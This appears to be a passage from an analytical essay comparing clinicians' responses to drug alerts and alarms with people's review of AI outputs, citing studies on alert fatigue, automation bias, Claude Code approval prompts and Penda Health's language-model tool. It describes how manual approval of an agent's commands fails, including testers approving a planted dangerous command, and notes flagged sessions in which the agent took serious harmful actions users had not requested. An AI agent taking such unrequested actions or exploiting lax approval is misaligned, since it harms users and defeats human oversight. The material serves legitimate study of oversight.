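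In a later study, also led by Bonafide, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times also grew by 15 percent with each hour of the shift, which looks more like ordinary tiredness. The researchers thought that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms might matter more than recent exposure.

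*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) found similar selectivity in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit. When no nurse was in the room, nurses arrived within 90 seconds for only 26 percent of critical alarms. But the typical alarm for low blood oxygen lasted just 10 seconds, and nurses carried devices that notified them of each one. They were more likely to come if the alarm lasted longer or signaled a slow heart rate, and they responded faster to clinically unstable infants.

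### Changing the alerts

Clinicians do not seem to have stopped paying attention to alerts altogether, since introducing an alert often changes what they prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. The proportion was lower in randomized trials (8 of 13), and most of the studies were of poor quality. Interaction alerts showed a benefit in five of the ten studies where their effect could be separated from that of other types.

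Changing existing alerts can help identify why clinicians override them. One option is to make serious alerts look different from the rest. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals using alert data from 2004. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, but only 34 percent at the other.

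That difference could mean that clinicians pay attention once they can tell which alerts are serious. But a rate of exactly 100 percent suggests that they could not override the most severe alerts, as in the Boston practices that Slight and colleagues studied. If so, the rate reflects the software's rules and not the clinicians' attention. The comparison also involved different hospitals, whose clinicians may have differed in other ways.

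A randomized trial in Philadelphia, led by Brian Strom, tested a "nearly hard stop", an alert that is difficult but not impossible to override. It appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Penn Medicine reported that clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, to 57.2 percent of these alerts, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had faced delays in getting a drug they needed, although none was harmed.

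The trial shows that a strong enough barrier changes what clinicians order, but not that it makes them think harder about the warning. Clinicians who weighed each case carefully would have dropped the dangerous orders and gone ahead with the necessary ones. The four delays suggest that the barrier sometimes stopped necessary orders too.

Removing alerts is a better test of whether clinicians' attention recovers. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off all its drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6 to 16 percent. When an order triggered only one alert, clinicians accepted 3.9 percent of interaction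 alerts after the change, up from 2.1 percent before.

That increase could have happened without any change in behavior. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9 percent of severe alerts and about 1.5 percent of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase. Acceptance of other types of alert is more informative because the hospital did not change those alerts. The hospital had hoped it would rise too, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7 percent and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent. Five months may have been too short for clinicians to change their habits, and they were still seeing many alerts.

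Results elsewhere are inconsistent. Ancker and colleagues cite a pediatric hospital that retired irrelevant alerts and saw pharmacists' override rate fall from 93 to 86 percent, which could again reflect a better mix of alerts. The Baltimore paper cites two cases where reducing alerts did not change the percentage accepted. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 81 percent of physicians felt overwhelmed by alerts, and reducing the noncritical ones improved efficiency without affecting prescriptions. Saving clinicians' time is a good reason to remove useless alerts, even if clinicians respond no better to the rest.

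*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) reports the most encouraging result, which comes from a simulator. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after mannequins while responding to a bedside monitor. Half of them heard 18 alarms, 10 of which needed no action. The other half heard 11, because the researchers had removed seven of those 10. The first group addressed 69 percent of their alarms, and the second group addressed 87 percent.

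The change in the mix of alarms could explain this increase too. Someone who addressed all eight actionable alarms and half of the others would address 72 percent of the full set and 86 percent of the reduced one, while paying the same attention to both. However, the share of addressed alarms that participants handled incorrectly also fell, from 9.5 to 2.6 percent, which is harder to explain this way and suggests that the lighter load helped. A hospital could test for the same benefit by applying Ray and colleagues' proposed measure to warranted alerts before and after removing the others.

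## Comparing alerts with human review of AI outputs

The third step of the argument is that people who review AI outputs are in the same position as clinicians who receive alerts. The main objection is that the two groups err in opposite directions. A doctor who overrides an alert rejects the software's advice, while a reviewer who rubber-stamps an AI output accepts it. Taken at face value, high override rates suggest that people will trust AI too little.

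A defender of the argument can reply that tired people choose the quickest option that lets their work continue, whether or not it agrees with the machine. Overriding the amlodipine alert takes a few seconds, while heeding it means finding another drug. Similarly, approving an AI agent's command takes one keystroke, while refusing it means working out what the agent should do instead.

Inattention could lead doctors to override alerts and reviewers to approve AI outputs, but the consequences differ. When a doctor overrides an alert without reading it, a trained person has still chosen the order for a patient they know, and the hospital loses only a second check. When someone approves an AI agent's command without reading it, no person has considered the command. The same lapse could therefore do more damage in AI review, and rates of harm after alert overrides are a poor guide to how much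 damage unread approvals would do.

People may also click because of what they have learned about the software, rather than because clicking takes little effort. Clinicians learn to discount irrelevant alerts, and reviewers who see a run of good outputs learn to expect more of them. But removing false alerts should make clinicians more attentive, whereas removing errors from AI outputs could make reviewers less attentive.

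### Approving actions and checking answers

Reviewing AI outputs covers at least two kinds of work: answering approval prompts from an agent, and checking a recommendation or draft before using it.

| | Drug alert | Approval prompt | Recommendation or draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The clinician, by placing an order | The agent, by proposing an action | Usually the model, but sometimes the person answers first |
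| What the easy click does | Keeps the clinician's order | Lets the agent's action go ahead | Adopts the model's output |
| How often something is wrong | Varies widely; about 1 alert in 14 was warranted in the Seoul study | Probably rarely | About 2 to 13 percent of outputs in some recent clinical studies |
| What checking costs | Reading a short warning about a known patient | Working out what a command would do | Repeating some of the work |

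A person who acts before the machine responds has something to compare its output with. The doctor who ordered amlodipine already had reasons for the order when the alert appeared, but a developer may have no opinion about an AI's proposed command until the approval prompt appears.

An alert also identifies the suspected problem, so the doctor only has to decide whether it is real. Someone checking a draft has to find the problem, usually without knowing if there is one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework in which error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the person can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. By that standard, checking a draft is harder than answering an alert, even for someone who is fully attentive.

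### Students who obeyed the alerts

Prescribing alerts can produce automation bias as well as overrides. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 students in the final two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each student entered prescriptions for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list had three or eight medicines, one of them clearly unsafe for that patient.

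For three patients, the software correctly showed an alert about the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and showed a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, there were no alerts, and the students knew this. The researchers told the students that testing had shown the alerts to be "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the system's built-in drug reference.

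| Alerts | Scenarios where students prescribed the unsafe medicine | Scenarios where students left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students overrode correct alerts in only 8.3 percent of scenarios, so correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points compared with no software. But students also followed false alerts in 64.3 percent of scenarios, leaving out a safe medicine 56.9 points more often than they did without software. When the software didn't flag an unsafe medicine, students missed it in 77.8 percent of scenarios, 28.7 points more than without software.

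These students did nearly the opposite of the clinicians who override nine alerts in ten. Fatigue can't explain the students' behavior, because nine patients are too few to wear anyone down. The students had heard that the alerts were accurate and had no experience of them being wrong, whereas practicing clinicians have years of it. This suggests that people's responses depend heavily on how reliable they think the software is. An override rate from a hospital with poor alerts is therefore weak evidence of how people will treat an AI system they consider good.

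The result also fits the reply about easy clicks. Students had to give a reason to override an alert, but they could obey it just by removing the medicine. They did not have to find a replacement, because their instructions were to deal with errors by not prescribing. Obeying therefore took less effort than overriding, which is rarely the case on a ward.

The 28.7-point increase in missed errors may overstate how often students assumed a medicine was safe because it had no alert. Whenever the software failed to flag the unsafe medicine, it also flagged a safe one. A student who removed the safe medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. A better test would have included scenarios where the software missed the error and showed no false alert.

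Interruptions and longer medication lists made no difference to automation bias. This is only weak evidence against overload as a cause, because the longer lists were barely harder for students even without alerts. Many students who rejected a false alert said they had consulted the drug reference, so checking worked for some students. But Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people looked at the information they needed and still made the error, and other research in which more accurate automation produced more automation bias.

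The students were inexperienced, with only seven reporting any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient was at risk. Practicing doctors might miss fewer errors.

### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence on approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The post announced that an automated check would by default replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic was arguing for that change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

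The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

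The fall from 17 to 5 percent is large in relative terms and is what we would expect from fatigue, but it explains little of the overall failure. If testers had caught 17 percent of the commands throughout, about 874 would still have approved the command, compared with the 910 who did. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 percent. Even after 50 prompts, when 95 in 100 testers missed the command, 83 would have missed it at the early rate.

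Something other than session length must explain most of the misses. Testers may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work with coding agents, in which case desensitization would explain more than the figures suggest. They may not have understood the commands. They may also have cared little about what happened in a test environment, since they were not working on their own projects. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster from the start.

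Anthropic used a model to grade harm, on a scale of 0 to 10, in sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Manual approval therefore fails on real work too, but this percentage doesn't show how many harmful actions users caught.

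In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97 percent of prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent and attributed this to "approval fatigue". Like a high override rate, a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if dangerous commands were rare.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted something different, not that they found an error, but they must have formed some opinion of the plan. So people using the same product, where approving is just as easy, do not approve everything. A plan concerns the user's own goals and a bad one can waste a lot of time, while a shell command is usually routine and may be hard to interpret. The effort and benefit of checking are therefore at least as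 plausible an explanation for users approving commands as a general loss of attention.

Developers can also avoid prompts, which hospital doctors usually cannot do with alerts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting the agent run shell commands without asking, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. Fatigue may therefore lead developers to avoid approval prompts as well as to answer them carelessly.

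### Clinicians checking AI answers

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

Clinicians in real clinics seem less likely to accept drafts uncritically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. But a clinician can edit a draft without catching its errors, for example by shortening a long-winded reply and leaving a wrong dose in it. Clinicians also have little time for checking. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes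 research at NYU in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds, and a careful check could easily take longer.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured more precisely when physicians go along with an error. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In the 48 decisions where the physician had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 31 times (64.6 percent).

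Whether physicians kept their own answer depended on how they judged the model's citations. They kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. Still, the physicians read and rated the sources rather than rubber-stamping the model's answers. They accepted wrong answers mostly when the evidence looked good, and they also rejected about a third of the correct answers that would have fixed their own mistakes.

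Committing to an answer before seeing the model's may have helped the participants. In that respect, the task was more like responding to an alert than approving a draft. The study had no group that saw the model's answer first, so it can't show how much difference the order made.

Explanations do not reliably protect people from bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses of written cases less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

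Pathologists did better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologists did harm by adopting its error in 12, or 0.2 percent of the total. That percentage is low partly because the model was seldom wrong. The 12 readings are 10 percent of the 120 errors, and the rate would be higher still if it included only errors that the pathologists would have avoided unaided. But 10 percent is far below the failure rates of Anthropic's testers and the physicians checking messages. Pathologists have to examine the tissue to do their job, so they have the evidence in front of them when the model is wrong.

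### Language-model alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' work. Like a drug alert, its tool, AI Consult, comments after the clinician acts, but it covers the whole visit and not just prescriptions.

An early version of the system gave feedback when clinicians asked for it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined 1,469 records from mid-2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of cases, although the model's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines. Yet of 115 actively harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record. Some of these may have matched what the clinician already planned to do. If not, clinicians in the same clinics ignored a lot of good advice and accepted more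 than half of the harmful advice.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell marks an alert the clinician can choose to open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. The designers tried to avoid alert fatigue by reserving red for serious problems. In early tests, too many red alerts concerned missing details of the patient's history, so they changed the threshold so that these gaps triggered red alerts less often.

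*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the new tool with colleagues who did not, across 39,849 visits. The software also checked the second group's work but did not show them the results, so the researchers could measure how often clinicians would end up with a red rating if they never saw an alert. Ordinary override logs lack this measure.

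At first, the alerts made almost no difference. Clinicians with and without the tool ended 35 to 40 percent of visits with at least one problem still rated red. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the rest. The alerts had failed early on partly because clinicians who wrote their notes late saw the alert after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

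The improvement shows that a high rate of ignored alerts can be reversed, at least over a few months and with managers watching. But fewer red ratings do not always mean better judgment. The best-scoring tenth of clinicians cut their rate of red ratings to zero, which they could have done by obeying every red alert, right or wrong. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of the visits where treatment stayed red, so the clinician's plan was acceptable in nearly a third of them.

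Korom and colleagues also found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that unusually high baseline error rates and a nonstandard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions.

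A later randomized trial in Penda's clinics, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, added no incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated 91.8 percent of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. They follow most drug alerts much less often, which fits the idea that clinicians pay more attention to better alerts. But the panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians must have followed the advice fully or partly in at least 484 of those, so the panel apparently often considered partial compliance inadequate.

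The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.
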